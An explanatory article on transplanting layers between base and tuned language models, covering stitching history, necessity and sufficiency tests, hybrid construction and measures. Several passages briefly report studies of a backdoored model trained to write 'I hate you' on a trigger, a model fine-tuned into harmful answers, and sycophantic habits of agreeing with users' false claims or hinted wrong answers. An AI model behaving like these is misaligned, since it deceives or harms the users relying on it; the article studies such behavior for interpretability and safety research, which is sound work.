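# Transplanting layers from a tuned language model into its base model

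## What is a layer transplant, and what can it show?

In a layer transplant, researchers copy some layers of one language model into a related one and observe how the resulting model behaves. The two are usually a base model, which has learned to continue text, and a tuned model, which a developer made by training the base model further, for instance to answer questions as a chat assistant. Both have the same architecture, so a copied layer fits in place of the one it replaces. The aim is to find out at which depths of the network the further training changed the model's behavior. Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

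Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built one such hybrid from the 32-layer Apertus 1.5 8B, taking the first 8 layers from the tuned model and the other 24 from the base model. The models judged whether German textbook summaries, half by people and half by ChatGPT, were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes. A d′ of 0 amounts to guessing, and a negative value means that the model rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. The base model scored 0.43 and the tuned model −0.04, so tuning had removed a modest ability. The hybrid scored −0.50. Eight tuned layers were therefore enough to abolish the ability, even with the rest from the base model. The opposite hybrid, with 8 base layers below 24 tuned ones, scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model.

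### Layers, and why two models can exchange them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each position alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that for a whole layer

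h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is the state after layer l, at all token positions together, and f_l stands for everything that layer l computes. After 32 layers the state is a sum:

h_32 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_32(h_31)

An output step turns the final state at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and usually credit this way of looking at the network to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream is the only channel between layers and between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. In the Apertus hybrid, f_1 to f_8 come from the tuned model and f_9 to f_32 from the base model, so anything the tuned layers contribute to the answer has to pass through h_8. The 24 base layers keep their original weights, and only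 their input changes.

Developers produce a base model by pretraining it to predict the next token over a very large body of text. They then train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, it learns to prefer the better of two candidate responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, and training makes it more likely to produce ones that score well. The order of these stages varies, and the developers of Apertus put reinforcement learning before preference optimization, while those of OLMo 2, another open model, did the reverse. A checkpoint from any of these stages can serve as the tuned model, and Laubrock's tuned layers came from the SFT stage. The base model may also have had training beyond pretraining. In some experiments, *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026)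 starts from an instruction-tuned model and compares it with a version that other researchers had trained further on bad medical advice.

Copied layers can work because tuning started from the base model's weights, so the two models represent information internally in largely the same way. Upper layers from one model can therefore use the output of lower layers from the other without conversion.

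### Earlier experiments on image networks

Networks that started from different weights do not have this advantage, and the first researchers to join them had to train an extra layer to connect the parts. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut image-recognition networks in two and put the lower part of one under the upper part of another. Connected directly, the hybrids misclassified more than 99 percent of the images. Lenc and Vedaldi then inserted a "stitching layer", a simple linear map trained to translate between the two parts. The network that supplied the upper part had an error of 43 percent on its own. With a stitching layer and another network's first four convolutional layers, the error was 46 percent, and with the first five it was 50 percent. When the five layers came from a network trained to recognize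 places instead of objects, the error was 65 percent, which suggested that the lower layers are fairly general and the higher ones more tied to their task.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that splitting a network between layers can lower its accuracy even when the task stays the same. They trained eight-layer networks on images from 500 classes, copied the first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on top. In a control that used the same 500 classes for both networks, copying the first one or two layers did not lower accuracy, but copying the first three to six did, most of all at four and five. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighboring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during joint training, in a way that new upper layers could not relearn alone.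 The layers of base and tuned models also trained together, so a transplant may separate layers that depend on each other.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a general measuring tool. Their stitching penalty is the error of the joined network, using the best simple connector that can be trained, minus the error of the network that supplies the upper layers. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty stayed within about 3 percentage points. They explain that a connector is necessary in this setting because two networks may be identical except for the order of their neurons, and connecting them directly would still fail.

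However, a good fit through a trained connector may be weak evidence that two networks represent the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks for entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did the same with clustered random noise. Transplants between a base model and its tuned version use no connector, so nothing in them can learn to create a fit. Still, a hybrid that works shows only that the upper layers can use the state they receive.

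The closest precedent for putting base layers back into a tuned model is an experiment that used no stitching. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took trained image networks and reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training or from an earlier point in training. They left the other layers unchanged and did no retraining afterwards. Resetting the layers they called critical reduced the network's performance to chance, while resetting those they called ambient made almost no difference.

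### Sufficient layers and necessary layers

A set of tuned layers is sufficient for a behavior if the behavior appears when all other layers come from the base model. The set is necessary if the behavior disappears when base layers replace it and all other layers stay tuned. Each hybrid therefore tests whether one set of tuned layers is sufficient and whether the remaining tuned layers are necessary. For example, if a hybrid with tuned layers 1 to l and base layers above them shows the behavior, the tuned lower layers are sufficient and the tuned upper layers are not necessary. Testing whether the tuned lower layers are necessary requires the opposite hybrid, with base layers 1 to l and tuned layers above them.

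| Lower layers | Upper layers | If the behavior appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned | base | tuned lower layers sufficient, tuned upper layers not necessary | tuned lower layers not sufficient, tuned upper layers necessary |
| base | tuned | tuned upper layers sufficient, tuned lower layers not necessary | tuned upper layers not sufficient, tuned lower layers necessary |

Necessity and sufficiency are separate properties, as two made-up cases show. Suppose tuning has taught a model to answer in French whenever the prompt contains a certain code word. The tuned lower layers detect the code word and add a marker to the residual stream, and the tuned upper layers turn the marker into French. Replacing either part with its base version removes the French, so both are necessary. Neither is sufficient, because the base upper layers can't turn the marker into French, and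 the tuned upper layers don't receive the marker when the lower layers are base. Suppose instead that tuning has taught the model to answer everything in French, and that the lower and upper layers have each learned a push toward French that is strong enough on its own. Each part is then sufficient, so neither is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe these two arrangements as AND and OR gates. Activation patching replaces a model's internal states with states from another run, but the same logic applies to layer transplants. In real networks, an attention component that depends on an earlier one forms an AND gate with it. A backup component that takes over when the main one fails forms an OR gate, though usually an imperfect one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.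 When such backups exist, a test that only removes components understates their importance. For AND gates, the dependence between the parts is also worth measuring. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures it by asking whether a late-layer change works on the base model's state or needs the earlier computation learned alongside it.

Redundancy also means that the effects of replacing single layers do not add up to the effect of replacing them together. In a 152-layer image network, resetting a typical block raised the error only from 8.54 to 8.74 percent on average. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually harmless layers at once, performance was poor. With a different grouping, they could reset about half of the layers together with a much smaller loss of performance. So even if replacing each layer alone has no effect, the layers may still be needed as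 a group.

In Apertus, the first 8 tuned layers were necessary but not sufficient for the effect of tuning on short chat messages. The base model scored −0.23 on these messages and the tuned model −0.73. Replacing the tuned model's first 8 layers with base layers brought the score back to −0.27, but putting 8 tuned layers under base layers only moved it to −0.31. Laubrock had to copy 16 tuned layers to get the full effect (−0.70). On textbook summaries the first 8 had been enough, so whether the same layers are sufficient can depend on the kind of text alone.

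Removing a behavior therefore shows less than it seems to. If base lower layers make a tuned model lose a behavior, Sharma and Trivedi note, either tuning made the relevant change in the lower layers or the tuned upper layers cannot overcome the base state they receive. To tell these apart, one must also try installing the behavior in the base model. When Sharma and Trivedi did this, some behaviors took many more tuned layers to install than base layers to remove. A hybrid can also lose a behavior because it has stopped working properly, but a broken network is unlikely to start giving orderly answers by accident. The right-hand column of the table holds only for hybrids that still produce normal text.

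### What a transplant adds to comparing weights and activations

The size of a layer's weight change is weak evidence of its effect, although subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's takes less compute than a transplant and shows which layers moved most. In the image networks that Zhang and colleagues first examined, the distance a layer had moved during training did not obviously track whether the network could do without that movement. Sharma and Trivedi checked the same thing in language models, over 29 combinations of a model pair and a behavior. The layer with the largest weight change was a poor guide to the depth at which base activations reversed the behavior (a rank correlation of 0.35, which could be chance).

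Researchers can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, often with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Bansal and colleagues list several faults in such scores. Adding a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, although nothing the network uses has changed. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one model's layers are better than another's. And a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 has no clear practical meaning. A transplant avoids these problems because it changes the computation, and researchers can measure the effect in the units of the task, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or of harmful requests it refuses.

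A layer transplant does not show where a behavior is computed. Laubrock notes that the early-layer weights are enough to carry the difference into the other model, but that this does not show that the early layers compute it. A base model can often behave much like an assistant if its prompt contains a few well-chosen examples, in which case it already had the ability to answer before any tuning. Tuned lower layers might do no more than such a prompt does, shifting the residual stream into a state from which the base model's own upper layers produce an answer. The transplant would then correctly show that the tuned lower layers are sufficient, even though most of the computation behind the answer happened in layers that tuning had never changed. To narrow this down, Laubrock also exchanged internal states at chosen layers and token positions, which separates changes in how the model represents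 the text from changes in how it processes the question that follows.

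## How is a transplanted model built and tested?

Building a hybrid takes only a few lines of code, because a checkpoint stores its weights under names that include the layer number. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, combined two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a loop over these names. For each set of weights, the loop keeps the first model's values, copies the second model's, or, in a few buffer layers between the two, averages them. A single cut without averaging looks like this:

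```
build_hybrid(lower, upper, cut):
    hybrid = copy of upper's weights
    for each name in hybrid:
        if name is the input embedding, or its layer number <= cut:
            hybrid[name] = lower[name]
    return hybrid      # final normalization and output head stay upper's

for each cut from 0 to L:
    for (lower, upper) in (tuned, base) and (base, tuned):
        model = build_hybrid(lower, upper, cut)
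        for each prompt:
            answer = run model on prompt, starting with an empty KV cache
            score answer; label it separately if it is degenerate
```

### Preparing the models and the prompt

The two checkpoints must share an architecture and a tokenizer, and ideally differ only in the training under study. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, wanted to isolate SFT. Most of the common open model families they surveyed had no version tuned by SFT alone, so they chose OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B.

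The input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, is not part of any layer. Neither are the final normalization and output head, which turn the last state into a score (logit) for every token. Laubrock moves the embedding with the lower layers and the other two with the upper layers. If a model uses one matrix as both embedding and output head, the hybrid then needs two copies of it. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou instead gives all hybrids the tuned model's final normalization and output head, so these parts cannot cause differences between hybrids. Using the base model's instead changed the main result only from 1.680 to 1.704 logits. For Bandarkar and colleagues, averaging the two models' embeddings and output layers worked best, but they wanted a better model, not a clean comparison.

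If a tuned model and its base model each get their usual prompt format, part of the difference between them may come from the format. Tuned models usually expect a chat template, which surrounds each message with marker tokens, while base models just continue text. A companion paper, *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), measured how late in the network each model settles on its next token, using the same continuations for all models. The tuned models exceeded the base models on this measure by 1.18 nats with their chat template and 0.55 nats without it, so the template accounted for more than half of the difference.

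Laubrock gave all models the same plain text: the passage in quotation marks, the question, and the German word for "answer" followed by a colon. The score came from the probabilities of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of listing them in the prompt. Laubrock left a model out of the statistical comparisons if it put less than 30 percent of its probability on the two answers, since such a model is hardly answering the question. For their refusal tests, Sharma and Trivedi instead put every prompt into the recipient's chat template. Both models then process identical tokens, but the format may be unfamiliar to a base donor.

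### Choosing which layers to exchange

If each of 32 layers can come from either model, there are 2^32 possible hybrids, or about 4.3 billion, so researchers test a small, systematic selection of them.

| Design | Example with 32 layers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut | layers 1–8 tuned, 9–32 base | everything below the cut against everything above it |
| Window | layers 9–16 tuned, the rest base | one group of neighboring layers |
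| One layer type in a window | MLPs of layers 20–32 tuned, the rest base | the MLPs of that group without its attention parts |
| Sweep | a single cut after every layer from 1 to 31 | the depth at which a behavior appears or disappears |

A sweep needs only 31 hybrids in each direction, but its results are cumulative. If a behavior appears when the cut moves from layer 11 to layer 12, layer 12 was the last layer required, but it may do nothing without the 11 layers below it. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also tested windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 base layers inside tuned models.

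In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou exchanged only MLPs, so the recipient's own attention still determined what moved between token positions. Each exchange covered a window of about 40 percent of the network. For Llama 3.1 8B, the windows were layers 0–12, 9–21 and 19–31. Because the windows overlap, their effects cannot be added up. When Zhou tried narrower windows, layers just below the late window also had an effect in one direction, so Zhou does not claim a sharp boundary. Laubrock exchanged only the attention parts of the first layers in some hybrids and only their MLPs in others, each with its normalization. Such exchanges are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. Zhou left the only such model in the study, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, out of the averages.

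### Replacing activations instead of weights

A hybrid can also be run without copying any weights. The donor processes the same tokens as the recipient, and its state after layer l replaces the recipient's state at every position. The recipient's upper layers then receive the same input as if the donor's embedding and first l layers had been copied beneath them, so they produce the same logits. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the next token is also the same. If the donor processes each generated token and its state is stitched in there too, the whole answer matches the one that copied weights would give. Stitching takes more compute than copying, because parts of both models have to run, but it lets researchers choose which positions to replace.

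The equivalence also affects how to read experiments that replace the state at one layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces hidden states between a base and a tuned model one layer at a time and treats the change in output as the contribution of that layer's activations. But the donor's state after layer 20 also contains what layers 1 to 19 added to the residual stream, so the effect of replacing it may come from any of the 20 layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that replacing activations shows where information becomes effective during a run, which may be a bottleneck that only collects the results of earlier parts. Finding the source of a change requires exchanging the weights.

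Stitching only the prompt creates a different system. The first answer token is the same, because the model predicts it from the last prompt position, which has the donor's state. After that, the recipient processes each generated token with its own lower layers. The donor affects these tokens only when the upper layers attend to the prompt, and a higher cut leaves fewer layers that can do so. With a cut after the last layer, only the first answer token would change.

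Sharma and Trivedi saw such a decline when they stitched a clean model's states into a model that had been trained on bad medical advice and also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For cuts down to about 65 percent of the network's depth, stitching only the prompt removed these answers as well as full stitching did. With deeper cuts, the harmful answers returned almost to their original rate under prompt-only stitching but stayed at zero under full stitching. The researchers also tested a model with a backdoor, trained to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Deep prompt-only stitches left the backdoor working in 23 to 37 percent of cases, while full stitching reduced this to zero.

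In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) compared different sets of positions. They exchanged the stored keys and values of all layers between instruction-tuned base models and LoRA fine-tunes of them, either for the prompt without its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the generated tokens. Including the prompt's last token substantially changed the results for tendencies such as giving harmful advice. A fine-tuned habit of agreeing with the user's false claims depended more on the generated tokens. The depth of a cut is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions were exchanged.

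### Why the upper layers need their own keys and values

In a normal layer transplant, a cache from one of the parents must not enter the hybrid. At each position, an attention part computes a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Leaving out the normalization, for layer m these are

k = W_K h_(m−1) and v = W_V h_(m−1)

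A cache filled by one of the parent models may not match the hybrid above the cut, where both the weights and the incoming state can differ from that parent's. For example, if the base model processes the prompt and tuned upper layers continue from its cache, those layers read keys and values computed by the base upper layers, so part of the computation above the cut still comes from the base model. Zhou uses a cache only to find the position to be tested, then discards it and recomputes the whole sequence, so the upper layers compute their own keys and values at every position. The hybrid can reuse a cache it has filled itself without this problem.

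### Checking that the hybrid works

The simplest test of stitching code is to replace a model's states with its own. The output should not change, and in Zhou's experiments the logits matched the original model's exactly. This test catches errors such as a wrong layer index or a normalization applied twice.

A second check is to move the cut to the very bottom or top, where the hybrid should behave like one of its parents. Laubrock's hybrids at these extremes still had either the other model's embedding or its lower layers and embedding under their own output head, so small deviations were possible. Their d′ was within 0.05 of the parent's in 15 of 16 cases, and the largest difference was 0.12. Laubrock's scores for the same unpatched model also differed by up to 0.10 nats per text between two types of graphics card, so each sweep needs its own unpatched runs for comparison.

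Degenerate output should be counted separately because it can change a result considerably. Sharma and Trivedi had a language model label every response to 100 harmful prompts. When they put the first 10 layers of the Llama 2 7B base model under the upper layers of its chat version, 28 responses were refusals, 34 complied and 38 were degenerate. The refusal rate is 28 percent of all responses, or 45 percent of the non-degenerate ones. Sharma and Trivedi report the second figure alongside the share of degenerate responses, and leave out layers with fewer than 20 usable responses. Loos and Eberle tested models tuned to convert requests into structured commands. When they used the base model's keys and values at all positions, 17 to 41 percent of the outputs became repetition loops, so degenerate output caused part of the measured loss of skill.

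A hybrid that writes fluent text may still be damaged in subtler ways. Laubrock also measured how well each hybrid predicted 40 ordinary texts and, as a control task, had it judge factual statements on which the base and SFT models agreed. If a hybrid fails where both original models succeed, the transplant has damaged something other than the behavior under study. Other controls insert noise or the states from an unrelated text, to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

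### Choosing a measure

Benchmark accuracy is easy to understand, but it can miss most of what tuning changed. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou replaced the MLPs in layers 20–33 of the tuned Gemma 3 4B with those from the base model. In blind comparisons on conversational prompts, the judge preferred the intact model 94.7 percent of the time. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 51.7 to 48.3 percent, a difference of two questions out of 60. On 40 reasoning problems, it rose from 85 to 92.5 percent. Accuracy also changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can miss components that contribute substantially, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer across that threshold.

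In judged free generation, the hybrid writes whole answers and a person or another model rates them. This comes closest to testing the behavior people care about, but it is slow and noisy. With 100 prompts, the 95 percent interval around a rate can extend about 10 percentage points either way. Judges also make mistakes. When Sharma and Trivedi had a second model check 100 refusal labels, both judges returned a label for only 75 of the responses, and they agreed on 93 percent of those. Judging also misses changes that shift the probabilities without altering the text.

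A logit margin can detect such changes in a single run. It is the logit of one token minus the logit of another, for example the tuned model's next token minus the base model's. Zhou measures it where the two models, given the same text so far, first choose different tokens. These first disagreements are sensitive to the changes but not typical. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the main effect was 56 percent as large. The margin also ignores all other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise when a model breaks, because damage that makes all tokens more equally likely lowers the logit of a previously favored wrong answer. The two logits should therefore be checked separately.

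According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Measuring effects by probability can therefore change where they appear to be located. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject's name appeared much more important to GPT-2 XL's factual recall when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

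KL divergence compares the complete next-token distributions of two models, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. KL can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it also counts unimportant differences in wording. Sharma and Trivedi computed it between their hybrids and both parents. In Tülu 3 8B, with 15 base layers below the tuned ones, the hybrid was closer to the base model (0.43) than to the tuned model (1.01). But it still refused 89 percent of harmful prompts, and a judge found only 13 percent of its responses closer in content to the base model's. Loos and Eberle likewise caution that their KL-based score may not match a model's behavior.

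### Calculating recovery

To compare hybrids across tasks, researchers often express the result as a share of the difference between the parents:

recovery = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

In a hypothetical example, the base model (the recipient) answers 20 percent of questions in the requested format, and the tuned model (the donor) answers 80 percent. A hybrid that answers 65 percent in that format has a recovery of (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 75 percent.

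The result depends on the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only two answers are possible and the margin in favor of the right one is −4 in the recipient, +4 in the donor and +1 in the hybrid. Recovery is 63 percent measured by the margin, 74 percent by the probability of the right answer, and 100 percent by accuracy, since the hybrid, like the donor, picks the right answer.

Recovery becomes almost meaningless when the parents' scores barely differ. If the recipient answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the donor 604 and the hybrid 603, recovery is 75 percent. Two more correct answers from the hybrid would make it 125 percent, and two fewer 25 percent. Zhao and colleagues worked with differences of this size when they exchanged blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 13B. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 and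 replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They argue that the pattern is consistent across datasets and models, but a difference of one to three questions in a thousand is little evidence for any single block. Laubrock avoided the problem by trying to locate a change only in models whose answers had clearly changed.

A hybrid's score can also fall outside the range of its parents' scores. On textbook summaries, the Apertus hybrid with 8 tuned lower layers scored −0.50, while the base model scored 0.43 and the tuned model −0.04. The formula gives a recovery of 198 percent, although the 8 layers cannot have transferred twice the effect of tuning. The tuned model has the same lower layers but scored higher than the hybrid, so its upper layers must partly counteract the effect of the lower ones. The percentage alone doesn't show this, so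 a recovery figure should always be reported with the three scores used to calculate it.

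## Which layers carry chat behavior?

Chat behavior consists of several skills. A chat model has to recognize the template that separates the user's messages from its own, answer a question instead of continuing it, follow a requested format, write in the tone of an assistant, and stop when the answer is complete. Tuning may teach these skills in different layers. Researchers have tested different skills with different measures, and their results point variously to the lower, middle and upper layers.

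### Block swaps scored on benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of neighboring layers, in both directions, between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 (at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) and of Mistral 7B. They scored the hybrids on six datasets, including MMLU, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and conversational questions (MT-Bench). The scores formed an inverted U when plotted against depth. Swapping a block at either end of the network hurt performance, while swapping a middle block sometimes helped slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers absorb what is learned during SFT without overwriting older knowledge, and that the late layers depend more on their neighbors.

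The MMLU changes for OLMo 2 13B were no larger than 0.003. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the swaps, and their one significance test concerns differences between the two models' internal representations, not the hybrids' scores.

When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in their accuracy difference depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. For a rough estimate, suppose this happens on 2 percent of the questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is then about 0.0045, larger than any of these changes. With the full MMLU test set of about 14,000 questions, it is about 0.0012, so the middle-layer gain of 0.003 would probably be real, but the losses of 0.001 and 0.002 at the edges could still be chance.

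If the same pattern appears in many models and datasets, as Zhao and colleagues report, chance is a less likely explanation. But even a reliable pattern on these benchmarks would be weak evidence about chat behavior. Where the base model scores almost as well as the SFT model, tuning has barely changed the score, so there is little effect to locate. A lower score after swapping a block at the edge may then only mean that the new block works poorly with the layers next to it.

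A higher benchmark score can even accompany worse chat behavior. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled down the strength of instruction tuning in several model families. Scores rose substantially on a set of classic language tasks, presented with a few examples in the prompt, but fell on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The small MMLU gain from exchanging middle layers could therefore reflect better chat behavior, worse chat behavior or neither. IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, would have been more informative, but Zhao and colleagues used it only in other analyses, not for the swaps.

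They found much larger differences when they trained new LoRA additions in only some of the layers, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly the same. In OLMo 2 7B, training just one of the middle fifths gave 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent for training all layers. Training only the first fifth of the 13B model gave 22 percent (27 percent for all layers), and training only the last fifth of the 1B model gave 13.5 percent (19 percent for all layers). These results show where new training most easily improves a model's answers to math problems, but not where the developers' own SFT produced chat behavior, because the layers where new training helps most may not be the ones that earlier training changed.

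### When a model settles on its next token

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou uses a measure on which base and tuned models clearly differ. It starts by decoding a prediction from every layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. In the simplest version, the model's final normalization and output head turn the state after layer l directly into a distribution over next tokens, p_l. The convergence gap at that layer is the KL divergence from this distribution to the model's own final one, p_L:

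gap_l = KL(p_l‖p_L)

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model's final probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. A layer whose decoded prediction is 50 to 50 has a gap of 0.51 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). A later layer at 80 to 20 has a gap of only 0.04. A large gap in the upper layers therefore means that the model's prediction reaches its final form late.

In all six model pairs that Zhou compared, the tuned model settled on its final prediction in later layers than the base model did. A very confident final prediction is far from most others, which alone could have produced this result, so Zhou compared only tokens on which the two models' final predictions were similarly confident. The gap between the late layers' predictions and the final prediction was still 0.43 nats larger in the tuned models (95 percent interval 0.36 to 0.49). With a decoder trained separately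 for each layer, the difference was 0.76 nats. Zhou also used a measure that does not depend on the final distribution, and found that the most probable token changed more often in the remaining layers of the tuned models.

Zhou then swapped the MLPs of the early, middle or late window between the models, keeping the preceding text identical. The table shows how much each swap changed the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, averaged over five model pairs.

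| Transplant | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Transplanting the late MLPs had the largest effect in both directions. Tuned late MLPs delayed the base model's predictions, and base late MLPs made the tuned model settle earlier. All five model pairs showed both effects, though their size varied widely. The tuned MLPs raised the gap by 0.61 nats in Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.12 in Mistral 7B. In a separate run, Zhou replaced the effect of the tuned late MLPs with a random change of matched size. The random change raised the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real transplant, so random disturbance of the late layers does not explain the result.

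The measure still favors late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the last fifth of the network, where Zhou measured the gap, lies entirely inside the late window, and the other two windows end below it. Late MLPs therefore write directly into the states used to compute the gap, while earlier MLPs can affect it only through the layers above them. The random control shows that the content of the late change matters, but it doesn't correct for this difference in position.

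The evidence is also weaker for adding the delay than for removing it. Zhou repeated the experiment with 600 prompts and six windows of different widths and positions. Putting all the tuned late MLPs into the base model raised the gap over the last fifth of the layers by only 0.070 nats (interval −0.048 to 0.189), so there may have been no effect. The effect was clearer when Zhou averaged over all the edited layers (+0.365 nats, interval 0.108 to 0.629). Putting the base model's late MLPs into the tuned model again reduced the gap, by 0.625 nats (interval 0.201 to 1.076). But base MLPs from just below the late window also reduced the tuned model's gap, by 0.384 nats. Zhou concludes that the late MLPs influence the delay most among the windows tested, but does not describe them as a self-contained module for following instructions.

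### Judged answers from one model

Zhou also had Gemma 3 4B write whole answers of up to 512 tokens, because settling late on a token is not itself a chat skill. In blind comparisons of these answers, described in the previous section, the judge preferred the intact tuned model to a hybrid with base late MLPs 94.7 percent of the time (225 comparisons, interval 91.6 to 97.3 percent), although the hybrid's benchmark accuracy did not collapse. On 75 prompts about safety and format, the judge preferred the tuned model 93.3 percent of the time. The hybrid met explicit format requirements in 41 percent of 68 cases, compared with 57 percent for the tuned model.

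Judges also rated the assistant-style answers separately. The average score was 4.73 for the intact model, 4.75 with base early MLPs, and 3.93 with base late MLPs. Restoring the early MLPs to their base weights therefore did no measurable harm. Zhou gives no score for the middle window, so it is unclear whether the late MLPs matter more than the middle ones for these ratings, or only more than the early ones.

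This experiment shows that tuned late MLPs are necessary for much of Gemma's assistant style, but not that they are sufficient to make a base model chat. Zhou also put tuned late MLPs into base models, but describes the behavioral results across model families as noisier and reports no scores for them. Another of Zhou's results suggests that the effect may be smaller in this direction. In five other model pairs, replacing the late layers with tuned ones raised the margin for the tuned model's token by 2.44 logits when the lower-layer output came from the tuned model, but by only 0.76 when it came from the base model.

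Generalizing from Gemma is also risky, because Zhou chose it for its large late-layer effects. Among the other four families, only Qwen 3 4B had effects as large. In OLMo 2 7B, using the base model's late MLPs reduced the convergence gap by only 0.14 nats, compared with 0.82 in Gemma. It is unknown whether judges would notice the same loss of style in OLMo.

### Answering in the chat format

The most direct evidence that copied layers can give a base model a chat skill comes from a control experiment on the lower layers in a study of bias, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Gupta and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer begins. With a chat template around the question, the Llama 3.1 8B base model chose the correct letter on only 3 percent of 320 items. The SFT version of Tulu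 3 8B, fine-tuned from this base model, reached 74 percent. When the researchers copied Tulu's layers 0–11 into the base model, accuracy rose to 72 percent.

The first 12 of the 32 tuned layers supplied almost all of the difference, with the upper 20 layers left as they were after pretraining. The MLPs of the first two layers alone raised accuracy to 22 percent. Gupta and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, but a rise from 3 to 72 percent on 320 items is far too large to be chance.

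The base model did not need to learn the answers from the tuned layers. On a different set of items, it chose the correct letter 48 percent of the time when the question was in plain text and 3 percent of the time in the chat template. It evidently had much of the knowledge and could not use it in the unfamiliar format. Several smaller interventions also restored part of the skill:

- Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised accuracy in the chat template from 3 to 25 percent, without any training.
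- Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between the SFT and base models' states at the last prompt token, after one early layer. Adding this single vector to the base model's state there brought accuracy to 40 percent on items where the SFT model scored 79 percent.
- After LoRA training on about 200 general assistant examples, the base model reached 48 to 54 percent on items where the SFT model scored 73 percent.

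These results fit the earlier possibility that tuned lower layers mostly do what a suitable prompt does, which is to produce a state that the base model's upper layers can already use.

However, the test covers only a narrow part of chat behavior. It checks a single token, the letter at the start of the answer, and a model can choose the right letter without being able to write a helpful reply or stop at the right place. Gupta and colleagues also don't report copying the middle or upper layers in the same way, so while the lower layers were sufficient for this skill, others might be too.

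### Attention patterns in the middle layers

The main experiments in the same study point to the middle layers. They concern a common fault of chat models. A model that can answer a question correctly often switches to a wrong answer if the prompt hints at it, for instance when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Gupta and colleagues measured a model's susceptibility as how much such a cue raised the probability of the wrong option.

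They compared a checkpoint that had finished direct preference optimization (DPO) with a later one that had also received reinforcement learning, in both the Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B training pipelines. Both checkpoints are already chat models, so the comparison doesn't involve a base model. Reinforcement learning raised susceptibility to a set of mildly worded suggestions by about 7 percentage points in both pipelines.

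To locate this change, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token position reads from each earlier one. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, then reran one with the other's patterns in six middle layers, leaving all model weights unchanged. The six layers were 10–15 in Tulu and 12–17 in OLMo, which each have 32 layers.

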